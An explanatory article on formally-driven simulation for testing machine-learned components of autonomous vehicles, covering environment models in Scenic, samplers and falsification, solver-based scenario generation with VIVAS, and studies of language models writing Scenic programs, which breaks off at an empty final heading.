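# Formally-driven simulation: generating test and training data for learned components from formal models

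## What formally-driven simulation is and how it differs from ordinary simulation testing

Formally-driven simulation is a method for testing machines that contain a *learned component*, a part produced by machine learning, such as a neural network that detects cars in camera images. Engineers first describe, in a language with an exact meaning, which situations the machine may meet and what it has to do in them. Software then draws concrete situations from that description, runs the machine through each one in a simulator, and checks the record of the run against the requirement. Most of the work so far concerns cars, aircraft and robots. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a toolkit from Berkeley, describes the idea as "simulation guided by formal models and specifications".

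Simulation is common in this field. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles by the time *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the practice. Formally-driven simulation differs from ordinary simulation testing in how testers choose the cases and in what justifies calling a run a failure.

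### System, environment and requirement

A formal check needs a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property (Φ) that the two together must satisfy (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, writes this as whether S ∥ E satisfies Φ, where ∥ means that the system and environment run in parallel and interact. A classical verifier returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, with a *counterexample*, which is a run that violates the property. A simulation search can also find a counterexample, but finding none does not prove that the property holds.

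S is the *system under test*, which for a car means the whole car, including its detector, controller, brakes and mass. E is the *environment model*, a formal description of the situations the car may meet, with constraints and often probabilities. Φ is the *requirement*, also called the specification. Engineers usually write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. An example from Seshia is G[0,τ](dist(vehicle, obstacle) > δ), which means that the distance between vehicle and obstacle exceeds δ at every moment from 0 to τ.

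Running the system and the environment model together creates a *closed loop*, in which what the system does changes what it senses next. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Time is discrete, and the environment model generates an initial scene e₀. At step i, the system computes its new state from the current scene and its own previous state, vᵢ = M(eᵢ, vᵢ₋₁). The simulator then draws the next scene from a probability distribution that depends on the current scene eᵢ, the system state vᵢ, and a hidden state of the world sᵢ, such as another driver's intentions. The sequence (e₀, v₀), (e₁, v₁), … is the *trace* of the run, and Φ is true or false of the trace. If the distribution did not depend on vᵢ, the loop would be open, and the system's actions would not affect the environment.

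### A braking example

The figures in the following invented example come from arithmetic, not measurements. A car approaches a stopped car at a speed v between 10 and 20 m/s, with every speed in that range equally likely. A camera with a neural network detects the stopped car at a distance r, which is 50 m in clear air and 30 m in fog. The probability of fog is 5% at any speed. The brakes act 0.5 s after detection and slow the car at 6 m/s². At least 2 m must remain between the two cars.

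During the reaction time the car covers 0.5v metres. Braking from v to a standstill takes v²/(2 × 6), or v²/12, metres. The margin over the required 2 m is therefore

margin = r − 0.5v − v²/12 − 2

and the car meets the requirement when the margin is zero or more. (A signed margin of this kind is a simple case of what the field calls a robustness value.)

In clear air the margin is smallest at 20 m/s, at 50 − 10 − 33.3 − 2 = 4.7 m, so the car never fails there. In fog the margin reaches zero when v² + 6v = 336, or at about 15.6 m/s. Between that speed and about 16.2 m/s, the car stops too close to the other car. Above 16.2 m/s it hits the other car, and a car that starts at 20 m/s is still moving at about 12.6 m/s on impact. Speeds above 15.6 m/s make up 44% of the range, and fog occurs in 5% of the runs, so the requirement fails in 0.44 × 0.05, or 2.2%, of runs. Thirty random runs all pass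 with probability 0.978³⁰, or about 0.51, so a tester who runs thirty simulations has about an even chance of missing the failure.

A real project has no formula that shows all this at once. The relation between fog, speed and outcome depends on a rendering engine, a network with perhaps millions of weights and a model of the vehicle, so testers learn about it one run at a time. The toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues organises that learning as a cycle. The environment model defines a space of possible situations, here speed and fog. A *sampler* picks a point in it, say 17 m/s in fog. The simulator builds the scene, renders the images, feeds them to the detector and moves the car as the controller commands. A *monitor*, a program that reads the record of the run, returns the margin, here −4.6 m. The margin goes back to the sampler, and the counterexample goes into a table with the speed and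 weather that produced it.

Dreossi and colleagues call a sampler passive if it ignores the returned number and active if it uses that number to pick the next point. Even passing runs can help an active sampler. For example, at 14 m/s the margin is 24.7 m in clear air and 4.7 m in fog, which is a reason to test more points in fog.

### Why the requirement covers the whole car

The detector is hard to test on its own because it is hard to say what a correct detector is. A sorting routine can be specified in one line, but a specification for a car detector would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a car. Nobody has such a definition. Labelled photographs are used instead, but they give the correct answer only for those photographs. Seshia and colleagues proposed leaving the component unspecified and stating precisely what the whole system must do. For example, the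 requirement that the system keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write down without referring to machine learning.

The braking example gives another reason. Detecting an obstacle at 30 m exceeds the requirement by 10 m when the car travels at 12 m/s but falls 8 m short at 18 m/s, even though the detector behaves identically in both runs. Whether 30 m is a fault depends on the car's speed and brakes, and an accuracy score over a set of images includes neither. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, argues more generally that safety requirements concern objects, their spatial relations and how these change over time, and that a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly.

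Working backwards from the system often produces a requirement for a perception component. At 20 m/s the car needs 10 + 33.3 + 2 = 45.3 m, so the detector has to respond at that distance or farther. Vin and colleagues write a similar condition for a perception system that estimates the distance to the car in front, requiring the estimate to be within a given error of the true distance. A simulator can check this condition because it sets the car's position and therefore has the true distance. Tests of single components also scale better, as Zhong and colleagues note, but they miss interactions between components. Although whole-system tests can capture those interactions, a collision does not by itself identify the component at fault.

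The sampler searches over *semantic features*, such as speed, weather, the position of a pedestrian or the colour of a parked car, and the simulator turns each chosen combination into images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and nearly every way of filling them in gives noise, whereas a situation in the braking example can be described with two numbers. The space of semantic features is therefore small enough to search, and a failure found there comes with a description that an engineer can use. In one experiment, Dreossi and colleagues found that a network missed traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. A search over pixels might have ended with an altered image that no camera would ever record.

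However, if a failure depends on something that the features leave out and the simulator never varies, such as a dirty lens, the search won't find it no matter how long it runs.

### Four ways of choosing the cases

Most simulation testing of vehicles follows one of the practices below, or a mixture of them.

| Practice | Who chooses the cases | What counts as failure | What "covered" means | What a clean result supports |
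|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying logs | Whoever drove the recorded route, and the traffic that day | Departure from the recorded behaviour, or contact with recorded traffic | Hours or miles of recordings | The system copes with recorded situations for as long as it stays near the recording |
| Hand-written scenarios | A test engineer | A pass mark for each scenario | Every scenario on the list has run | The system passes those exact cases |
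| Unguided random simulation | A random number generator, over ranges that a tester sets | Usually a crash or another built-in event | Number of runs or simulated miles | Failures are probably not common, if the ranges and odds resemble the road |
| Formally-driven simulation | A sampler, within an environment model that engineers wrote | Violation of Φ, often with its size | The part of the model's situations that the runs reached | The search found no violation within the model; with random draws from the model, also a bound on the failure rate |

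Log replay is realistic because everything in the log happened, but it is open-loop. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing (2025)* points out that recorded traffic cannot adapt to new behaviour by the vehicle, so any departure from the recording breaks the interaction and weakens the evaluation. Recorded sensor data cannot adapt either. Suppose the human driver in the log began to brake 45 m from a stopped car, but the system under test begins at 30 m. Once their motions differ, the recorded images no longer show the road from the test vehicle's position.

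Some simulation is only partly closed-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates fresh images for the vehicle under test, but the other road users follow their recorded paths and do not react to that vehicle. Full closed-loop simulation replaces those recordings with algorithms, which the same paper warns may be unstable or unrealistic. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) calls the ability to react one of the main reasons to simulate, and finds existing evaluations of it insufficient. Closing the loop therefore makes it necessary to check whether the simulated drivers respond as real ones would.

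Hand-written scenarios usually close the loop, but each tests only one set of conditions. Zhong and colleagues distinguish a *logical scenario*, which gives ranges (a speed between 10 and 20 m/s), from a *concrete scenario*, which gives exact values (15 m/s). An engineer who knows about the fog problem might sensibly write two concrete tests for the braking car: full speed in clear air, and 15 m/s in fog. Both pass, with 4.7 m and 1.75 m to spare, but in fog the failures begin at 15.6 m/s. Such tests are still worth keeping, since a known accident should be retested after every change to the software, but they reveal very little about the conditions between them.

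Random simulation does reach the gaps, but only as often as they come up by chance. In the example, 95% of the runs take place in clear air, where nothing can fail. Real accidents are far rarer than one run in 45. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of road driving to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated system is 20% safer than the average human driver. Simulated miles are cheaper, but accidents are just as rare in them when the simulation is undirected.

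The line between random and formally-driven simulation is less sharp than it looks in the table. A passive sampler that draws at random from a written environment model, with a monitor for Φ, counts as formally-driven because both the distribution and the requirement are explicit. Passive sampling also supports claims about probability, whereas guided search does not. Vin and colleagues observe that falsification, the search for a violating run, is useful for finding counterexamples but provides no probabilistic guarantee. If an active sampler finds 60 failures in 100 runs of the braking car, the failure rate under the model is still 2.2%. Testers have to decide whether they want to find failures or estimate how often they occur, because a single batch of runs rarely does both well.

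Coverage is the least settled of the columns. An older measure counted how many of a network's neurons the tests had activated, which Zheng and colleagues regard as weak evidence about a system's safety. They would measure whether the tests have exercised the relevant objects, relations and state changes, and the known hazards. This seems right, but any such measure is relative to the model, and so is the failure rate. The 2.2% depends on the assumption that people drive as fast in fog as in clear air, and if they slow down, the true figure is lower.

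### Proof about the network itself

All of these practices run the system on a finite number of cases, whereas network verification tools try to prove something about infinitely many inputs at once. A typical result is that no small change to the pixels of a given image, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer. For the inputs it covers, such a proof is stronger than any amount of testing. But fog changes most of the pixels in an image by a lot, so a proof about small changes to a clear photograph doesn't apply to the braking car's problem. Zheng and colleagues stress that such results hold for specified sets of inputs and under assumptions about the model, and that somebody still has to connect them to the system as a whole.

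Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that verifying a network alone cannot provide guarantees about an autonomous system, because those guarantees are not properties of the network in isolation. He finds that existing tools for proving properties of the closed loop are limited in generality (many cover only a finite period of time) and depend on a large amount of code that must itself be correct.

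Within those limits they have had some success. Zheng and colleagues cite a proof for an emergency braking system in which a learned controller acts on a mathematical model of the vehicle. Watson et al. (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, bound the probability of error for a model of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They note that statistical simulation needs less computation than their method and gives a different type of guarantee. Simulation also has the practical advantage of taking the system as it is. Dreossi and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box so that their method applies to the simulators that industry already uses, while a proof usually requires more knowledge of what is inside.

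### Where the idea came from

Chip designers have used a similar method, constrained-random verification, since the 1990s. An engineer declares constraints on the values of a circuit's inputs, and a constraint solver generates random values that satisfy them (*Constrained Counting and Sampling*, 2018). At IBM, for example, an engineer could ask for a batch of tests in which every "add" instruction had at least one operand larger than 9999, and the generator filled in the rest at random. *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) reports that many such tests exercise the same functions, and that senior engineers spend much time adjusting constraints by hand to reach functions that no test has exercised.

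Software engineers developed a related practice called model-based testing. *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches* (Utting, Pretschner and Legeard, 2012) defines it as deriving test cases from models of the system, its environment, or both.

The use of feedback came from control engineering. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) measured how close a run came to violating a temporal logic requirement and used that measure to guide a random walk over the system's inputs. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switching, as a car with an automatic gearbox does. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) reported that on complex models this kind of search found violations of properties more consistently than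 uniform sampling did.

Seshia and colleagues brought these lines together in 2016 and applied them to machine learning. One of the five challenges they named was to use formal methods to generate training and test data for learned components systematically. They proposed randomised algorithms whose outputs would have to be legal inputs, resemble real-world examples, and satisfy a constraint on their distribution. They also counted simulation-based hardware testing as formal verification in a broad sense, even though it searches for violations with best-effort heuristics. Data generation was still largely a proposal at that point. The toolkit of Dreossi and colleagues followed in 2019, and it used environment models written in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language from the same group.

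A 2022 revision of the programme kept S, E and Φ but rearranged the challenges. Data generation became part of a wider challenge about computational engines, designing components that are correct from the start became a separate challenge, and the search over semantic features became one of fifteen principles. The revision also cited uses on industrial-scale driving and aerospace systems. Zheng and colleagues have since extended the agenda to systems built around large pretrained models. They propose letting these models draft requirements and scenarios from traffic law or accident reports, provided symbolic tools check the drafts before anyone runs them.

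## Writing the environment model as a probabilistic program

Besides ranges, a usable environment model has to express how the objects in a situation relate to one another. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that if software placed twelve cars on a road map at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. The paper proposes writing the model as a *scenario program*, code in which some values are random, so that each run produces one concrete situation. It introduces a language for these programs, also called Scenic, which keeps most of Python's syntax and adds phrases for geometry and movement.

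### The braking example in Scenic

Here is the invented braking example in current Scenic syntax, which puts `new` before each object (the 2020 version did not):

```
param map = localPath('town.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model

fog = Discrete({0: 0.95, 1: 0.05})
param fog_on = fog

ego = new Car with speed Range(10, 20)
stopped = new Car ahead of ego by 60,
    with requireVisible False

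require stopped in ego.lane
terminate when ego.speed < 0.1
```

The first line names the file that contains the road map. The `model` line loads a driving library that defines cars, lanes and the direction of traffic. The library works with more than one simulator, and Fremont and colleagues ran one program unchanged in two of them.

`Discrete` draws a value according to weights, so 5% of scenes have `fog` set to 1 and the rest have it set to 0. The `param` line passes that number to the simulator. Scenic doesn't interpret the number, so someone has to write the few lines of code that render fog when the value is 1.

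`ego` is Scenic's name for the reference object, here the car under test. The program sets only its speed, which `Range` draws uniformly between 10 and 20 m/s. The library supplies its position, a random point on a road, and its heading, which follows the traffic there. The program gives `ego` no driving instructions because the car's own software drives it. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) divides the work in the same way. Its Scenic programs set the tested vehicle's start and destination and leave every other decision to Autoware, an open-source driving system.

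The phrase `ahead of ego by 60` leaves 60 m between the two bumpers, which is beyond the 50 m at which the detector responds in clear air. Such phrases are specifiers, and Scenic works out the order in which to evaluate them. For instance, it has to determine the stopped car's length, which depends on the make, before it can place the car's centre. `requireVisible False` switches off the 2020 version's default requirement that every object be visible from `ego`, for which the standard viewing distance was 50 m. With that requirement on, the sampler would discard every scene and never finish.

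On a bend, the point 60 m straight ahead may lie in a field, so the `require` line keeps only scenes in which the whole stopped car is in the tested car's lane. The last line ends the run when the tested car has almost stopped.

The environment program omits several figures from the example. The detection distances, the half-second delay and the braking rate belong to the system under test, and the 2 m gap belongs to the requirement Φ. Scenic's `require` constrains the environment rather than stating Φ, and Scenic discards any run that violates it. A tester who wrote "the cars must always stay 2 m apart" as a `require` statement would therefore discard every failing run and find no failures.

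### Behaviours and interrupts

The stopped car does nothing, so the program describes a starting scene and no more. Suppose instead that the car in front is moving, and brakes hard when the tested car gets close:

```
behavior StopWhenFollowed():
    trigger = Range(20, 40)
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=10)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

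lead = new Car ahead of ego by 60,
    with requireVisible False,
    with behavior StopWhenFollowed()
```

A behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation. At each time step, Scenic collects the behaviours' actions, sends them to the simulator, advances it by one step, and reads back the new positions and speeds. `take` issues an action for one step. `do` hands control to another behaviour, here a library routine that keeps a car in its lane. Scenic draws a value for `trigger` once, when the behaviour starts. If that line were inside a loop, Scenic would draw a new value on every pass.

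Scenic checks the `interrupt` condition at the start of every step. While it is false, the car in front follows its lane. Once the tested car comes within the trigger distance, Scenic suspends the lane following and the car in front brakes fully for one step. The condition will usually still hold at the next step, so the braking continues. But if the tested car has slowed enough for the gap to reopen, the car in front resumes its lane following. Its behavior therefore depends on what the tested car does, as a closed loop requires.

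A behaviour can have several interrupts, and later ones override earlier ones. Fremont and colleagues use this to write a driver who follows a lane, overtakes anything slow, and stops either activity when a collision is a few seconds away, without changing the lane-following code. A program can also combine whole scenarios by running two at once, running them in sequence, or picking one at random from those the current road allows, so that a driver running a red light appears only at a junction.

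A tutorial from CARLA, the driving simulator, uses interrupts for both cars. The front car follows its lane and brakes hard within 15 m of any object, and the rear car brakes within 12 m of another car. It is a good first program to read, but it doesn't test any driving software, because Scenic drives both cars. An engineer can add a test by replacing the rear car's behaviour with the real software.

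### What the program means

Let x stand for all the random choices in one run: the fog, the speed, the place on the map. Without its constraints the program defines a probability density p(x). Let C(x) be 1 if x satisfies every `require` statement and 0 if not, and let P(C) be the probability that a run satisfies them all. The program then stands for the conditional distribution

p(x | C) = p(x) · C(x) / P(C)

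If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, x is then uniform between 0.5 and 1. Each draw from the full distribution gives a scene and, when objects move, a *policy*, a function from the history of the run to the next actions. The simulator handles the physics, so the program does not fix any trajectories.

Scenic also has soft constraints, such as `require[0.5] B`, which enforces the condition B with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. Fremont and colleagues state that B then holds in at least half of scenes. This guarantee requires the sampler to decide at random once per scene whether to enforce B, and to keep that decision while it retries. Suppose B is "there is fog", which has a probability of 5%. Fog then appears in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 52.5%, of scenes. If the sampler instead decides again on every retry, it rejects most of the attempts where B is enforced,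 and fog appears in only 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 9.5%, of scenes.

Either way, the constraint changes the failure rate even though the car stays the same. With fog in 52.5% of runs, the braking car fails in about 23% of all runs, compared with 2.2% under the original program. The higher rate is useful for collecting failures, but it is not an estimate of the car's risk.

In Ito and Azumi's experiment at a blind junction, tighter constraints on the other vehicle produced more edge cases. They counted a run as an edge case if the two vehicles would have collided within 3 seconds on their current course, or passed through the same point less than 2 seconds apart. When the other vehicle could start anywhere on its approach road and was released after a random delay, 10 of 25 runs were edge cases. When they confined it to a band near the junction and released it as the tested car approached,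 20 of 25 were. The average computing time per edge case fell from about 260 to 110 seconds. The samples are small, and the placement and timing changed together, so the results don't separate their effects. Part of the gain came from avoiding wasted runs, since in six of the 25 less constrained runs the other vehicle did not cross enough of the junction for a measurement.

### Rejection and pruning

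Scenic draws from the conditional distribution by *rejection sampling*. It runs the program, checks the constraints, and if any fails, discards the scene and starts again. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines. Each accepted scene takes 1/P(C) attempts on average, so tighter constraints require more attempts.

The probability of satisfying several independent constraints is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose a program places three cars independently along 10 km of road and then requires each of them to be within 100 m of the tested car. Each car meets this requirement with a probability of 0.02, so all three do with a probability of 0.000008, and generating one scene takes 125,000 attempts on average. The usual remedy is to write the relation into the placement, with a phrase such as `ahead of ego by Range(5, 100)`, so that no scene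 has to be rejected for violating it.

Scenic can remove regions that cannot satisfy the constraints before it starts sampling. For example, the centre of a 2 m wide car must be at least 1 m from either edge of the road, so on a 7 m wide road Scenic can shrink the band of candidate positions from 7 m to 5 m. Similarly, a car that must enter a junction within 5 seconds and cannot exceed 12 m/s has to start within 60 m of it. Scenic can also use constraints on direction. The tutorial *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that must be within 5 m of a taxi and turned 15 to 45 degrees away from it. Cars roughly follow their roads, so Scenic can drop every stretch of road that has no suitably angled road within 5 m.

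This pruning does not change the distribution, because it removes only positions that the constraints would have rejected. Scenic can prune this way because it forbids programs from branching on random values outside behaviours, which keeps the geometry simple enough to analyse in advance.

Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. In Ito and Azumi's tests, with up to 16 other road users, drawing a scene took less than 0.1 seconds, while running and restarting the simulator took up most of the time. Rejection therefore takes little time when constraints apply to the starting scene. It takes longer when they apply to later events, because Scenic checks `require always` at every step and `require eventually` only when the run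 is about to end, so part or all of a simulation has run before a violation is found. A program whose constraints have zero probability never produces a scene. Constraint-based alternatives include the 2.0 series of the industry standard OpenSCENARIO.

### Probability or free choice

For each quantity in the model, the engineer has to decide whether to give it a probability or leave it free within bounds. Verification of device drivers and similar software has traditionally left the environment free to do anything the constraints allow, and the system has to handle all of it. This approach is cautious and doesn't require estimating how often each behavior occurs.

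In a road model, placing no limits on other drivers gives useless results, because some sequence of their moves nearly always ends in a crash. Suppose a parked car may pull out and stop at any distance ahead of the braking car. At 20 m/s, a car with a perfect detector and no reaction time still needs 33.3 m to stop, plus the 2 m gap. If the parked car pulls out 20 m ahead, the requirement fails whatever the software does. A search will find this case almost at once, along with thousands like it, and none of them helps improve the detector.

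Bounds deal with part of the problem. The engineer might let the parked car stop between 20 and 60 m ahead and require the distance to exceed v²/12 + 2, so that a perfect system could always pass. If speed and distance are random, this constraint discards fast scenes more often than slow ones. At 10 m/s every distance in the range is acceptable, but at 20 m/s only those above 35.3 m are, so the highest speed appears 62% as often as the lowest. The bound is also open to dispute, because a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching a row of parked cars and so could have avoided some of the accidents that it rules out as unavoidable.

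Where reliable frequencies exist, probability gives more useful answers. Weather records can supply the 5% for fog. Fremont and colleagues drew the colours of their simulated cars from published statistics on real ones. For a quantity without such data, Scenic lets the program declare an external parameter, which need not have a fixed distribution and whose values an outside search tool chooses. The choice determines what the results mean, as the braking example shows:

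| Speed, 10 to 20 m/s | Fog | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | Random, 5% | The car fails in 2.2% of runs |
| Free | Random, 5% | The car fails in at most 5% of runs, whatever the speed |
| Free | Free | Some combination of speed and fog makes the car fail |

The middle row is often the best choice because it uses the only measured frequency and requires no assumption about how fast people drive. Errors in estimated frequencies should carry through to the result. If the records only place the frequency of fog between 3% and 8%, the first row becomes a range from 1.3% to 3.5%.

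### How environment models go wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to leave something out. The braking program has no variable for a wet road. If the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s² in the wet, stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m, and the margin in clear air drops from 4.7 m to −12 m. Every clear-air run of the program as written will still pass. Developers usually discover such an omission when a real car fails in conditions where the simulated one always passed. They can notice it earlier if the simulator varies the missing quantity by itself, because runs with the same recorded speed and weather will then end differently.

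In Ito and Azumi's simulations, giving a car the positions of hidden road users from roadside sensors reduced the collision rate from 78% to 40%. But they acknowledge that the simulator supplied those positions exactly, with no network delay, lost messages or sensor error. The benefit on a real road would probably be smaller.

False independence is harder to spot, because every line of the program can look reasonable. The braking program draws speed and fog separately. If drivers actually slow to between 10 and 16 m/s in fog, the failure rate falls from 2.2% to about 0.4%, and the crashes at 20 m/s in fog hardly ever arise. Drawing speed from `Range(10, 20 - 4*fog)` fixes this by lowering the top speed to 16 m/s when `fog` is 1. Similarly, a listing in the tutorial by Seshia and colleagues, for an aircraft that steers by camera along a taxiway, draws the cloud type uniformly from six values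 and, independently, the amount of rain uniformly from 0 to 99, so heavy rain is equally likely under every cloud type. This error shows up as counterexamples with combinations that a pilot or driver would call absurd.

A modeler can also make two random values dependent by mistake. In Scenic, a variable assigned a random value keeps that value for the whole run. If two cars share a variable for how far they deviate from the road's direction, they always deviate by the same angle. The function `resample` draws a new value for the second car.

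Invented probabilities matter least when a program is used to search for failures and most when it is used to estimate how often they occur. Fremont and colleagues tested a simple driving agent that turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The agent was required to stay more than 5 m from the other car at all times, and it failed in about 21% of 2,000 simulations on one map and 17% on another. They drew the other car's speed uniformly from 5 to 12 m/s, and the distance at which the light changed uniformly from 10 to 20 m. Neither distribution was based on traffic data, so the percentages apply only to this program and should not be read as accident rates, even for drivers who run red lights.

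A quick way to check whether a finding depends on the invented weights is to change them and rerun the program. If fog becomes twice as likely in the braking program, the failure rate doubles to 4.4%, but the failures still begin at 15.6 m/s in fog.

### Scenario programs written by language models

Writing these programs takes time and some skill, but the source material already exists as prose in accident reports and vehicle regulations. ScenicNL (2024) was an early attempt to translate such prose with language models. It turned California accident reports into Scenic programs by chaining several model calls and feeding compiler errors back for correction. According to *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), ScenicNL's developers reported that 90% of its programs were syntactically correct, but the result is hard to reproduce because the system relies on outdated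 programming interfaces.

A later study by Xu, which Bauerfeind and colleagues also summarise, shows that programs with correct syntax can still fail to produce a valid simulation. On 100 crash cases, a bare request to the model produced a program that compiled 9% of the time. Adding worked examples raised this to about 80%, and combining examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 90%. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained specially for the task, reached 99.9%, but only 58.7% of its programs produced a valid simulation, and a program that runs may still describe the wrong crash.

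Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models on 30 test descriptions, using 14 ways of prompting. Four models were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and nine were open code models with between 0.5 and 34 billion parameters. They also asked 11 researchers in the field to rate the output of five models. GPT-4o came first, and Qwen2.5Coder with 14 billion parameters, which a laboratory can run on its own machines, reached about 88% of GPT-4o's rating. Larger open models did little better. Supplying similar examples from a library helped the smaller models most. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores will become outdated sooner than the finding about examples.

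Regulations are harder material than short descriptions. For *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 scenarios from United Nations vehicle regulations, American crash studies and a driving benchmark. Their system splits a description into road layout, tested car, other road users and end conditions, then writes the code for each part using the earlier parts as context. 76% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 30% for a method that assembles stored snippets and 16% for one that writes the whole program at once. On a second measure, which they call framework accuracy, the scores were 58%, 11% and 11%. These gaps are large, but Gao and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, on their own benchmark. The 16% is also far below the 80 to 90% in Xu's study. The two studies used different texts and models, so comparing compile rates between them gives only weak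 evidence about which method is better.

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) avoids the syntax problem by using hand-written templates, rather than the language model, to produce the Scenic program. GPT-4o mini reads a crash report and its sketch, fills in a form with fixed fields for weather, road type, vehicles and the broken traffic rule, and is then prompted to check each entry against the report. The templates turn the form into a program. Compared with forms based on human reading, the entries for weather and road were all correct, those for the vehicles' movements were 98% correct, and those for the broken rule 97%. Across 2,000 variations, the simulations consistently reproduced the intended violations. However, this approach covers a narrower range of situations. The templates cover four road layouts, the form's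 only vehicle types are cars and trucks, and every daytime crash takes place at noon.

None of these figures measures how long an engineer spends on repairs. The closest is edit similarity, which measures how many characters someone would have to change to turn the model's program into a reference program. It tracked the experts' ratings more closely than the other text measures in Bauerfeind and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues let the user correct the interpretation in a chat before the system writes any code, so some of the repair happens earlier.

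Some errors are hard to notice because the program still compiles, runs and looks sensible. When the system of Gao and colleagues finds no clear mention of the weather in a description, it sets the scene at noon under a clear sky. Safa and colleagues also fill gaps in a report with default values. Suppose a police report on the braking car's crash gives the speed and the position of the stopped car but omits the fog. The generated program would match the report but simulate clear air, where the car never fails. The program should therefore mark such defaults as assumptions, so that an engineer can replace them with a range.

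## Generating scenarios from a model with solvers

A scenario program produces a rare combination only as often as its probabilities allow. In the braking example, a tester needs 40 runs on average to see the car in fog at more than 15 m/s. A *solver* is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. It can produce such a scene directly, because the tester states the combination as a condition. Solvers can also produce sequences of events that are rare in random traffic, such as two cars changing lanes one after the other around the tested car.

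### Asking for a scenario by denying it

VIVAS, a framework that began in a project funded by the European Space Agency, gets its scenarios from a model checker. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta adapted it to cars in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. The tester first writes a *transition system*, which consists of variables, their permitted starting values, and rules for how the values may change at each time step. One part describes the environment, such as the lanes, positions and speeds of other cars, and another is a rough model of the system under test. The requirement is a separate input, written in temporal logic.

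The tester then chooses *predicates*, statements that are true or false of a state, such as "there is fog" or "the other car is ahead on the left". A combination of predicate values, possibly in a set order, makes an *abstract scenario*. To find an example, VIVAS gives the model checker the claim that the scenario cannot occur. The checker searches the transition system for a run that violates this claim, which is a run in which the scenario occurs. This counterexample serves as a plan for the test and does not yet show any failure of the car.

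For the braking car, two predicates (fog, and speed above 15 m/s) give four abstract scenarios. The model checker might refute the claim "fog and a speed above 15 m/s never occur together" with a counterexample run that has fog, a speed of 17 m/s and a stopped car 60 m ahead.

The next step, concretisation, turns this plan into exact simulator inputs. One abstract scenario corresponds to many concrete ones, so a sampler picks values from the ranges that the plan leaves open, here a speed between 15 and 20 m/s. The car fails in fog above 15.6 m/s, so a speed drawn uniformly between 15 and 20 m/s has an 88% chance of exposing the failure. Running each of the four abstract scenarios once therefore has the same chance of finding it, compared with about 9% for four random runs of the original scenario program. This gain depends on the tester including a predicate for fog, because the solver only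 combines the predicates it is given.

VIVAS treats the simulator as a black box that runs the concrete scenario and returns a record. A monitor translates the record back into predicates and checks whether the run met the requirement and whether the intended scenario took place.

### Four verdicts

The two checks give four possible results:

| | Requirement met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
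| **Intended scenario took place** | The test passes, and the tester counts the scenario as covered. | The tester reports a relevant failure and passes the run on for diagnosis. |
| **Intended scenario did not take place** | The scenario remains uncovered. The tester checks whether the model or the concretisation is too crude. | The tester keeps the failure, investigates it, and looks for what the model left out. |

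The check on the scenario prevents a common kind of false pass. Suppose a bug in the fog-rendering code makes the simulator show clear air. The braking car stops in time, and a monitor that checked only the requirement would record a pass in fog. VIVAS does not count this run toward coverage. A run can also fail the requirement without matching the intended scenario. For example, a car meant to travel at 14 m/s in fog might crash because its software sped up to 17 m/s before the detector responded. The crash is a real failure, and it also shows that the model of the car's speed is wrong.

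A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model is *conservative*, meaning it allows everything the real system can do. Goyal and colleagues consider this extremely hard to ensure for components that rely heavily on machine learning. VIVAS does not need a conservative system model, because that model only helps to choose the tests. The simulator runs the actual software, and the monitor comes from the requirement and the environment model alone. Suppose an engineer wrongly assumes that the detector responds at 50 m in all weather. Using this assumption, the engineer would prove the braking car safe. The model checker would still produce the scenario with fog and high speed, and the simulation would end in a crash.

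A poor system model can still prevent tests from being generated. If the same engineer asks for a scenario in which the tested car is still moving within 5 m of the stopped car, the model checker will find none, because the modeled car detects the stopped car at 50 m and stops at least 6.7 m away. In fog, however, the real car does get that close while still moving. Testers can reduce this risk by defining scenarios in terms of the environment rather than the tested car's behavior.

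### Four driving agents on a simulated highway

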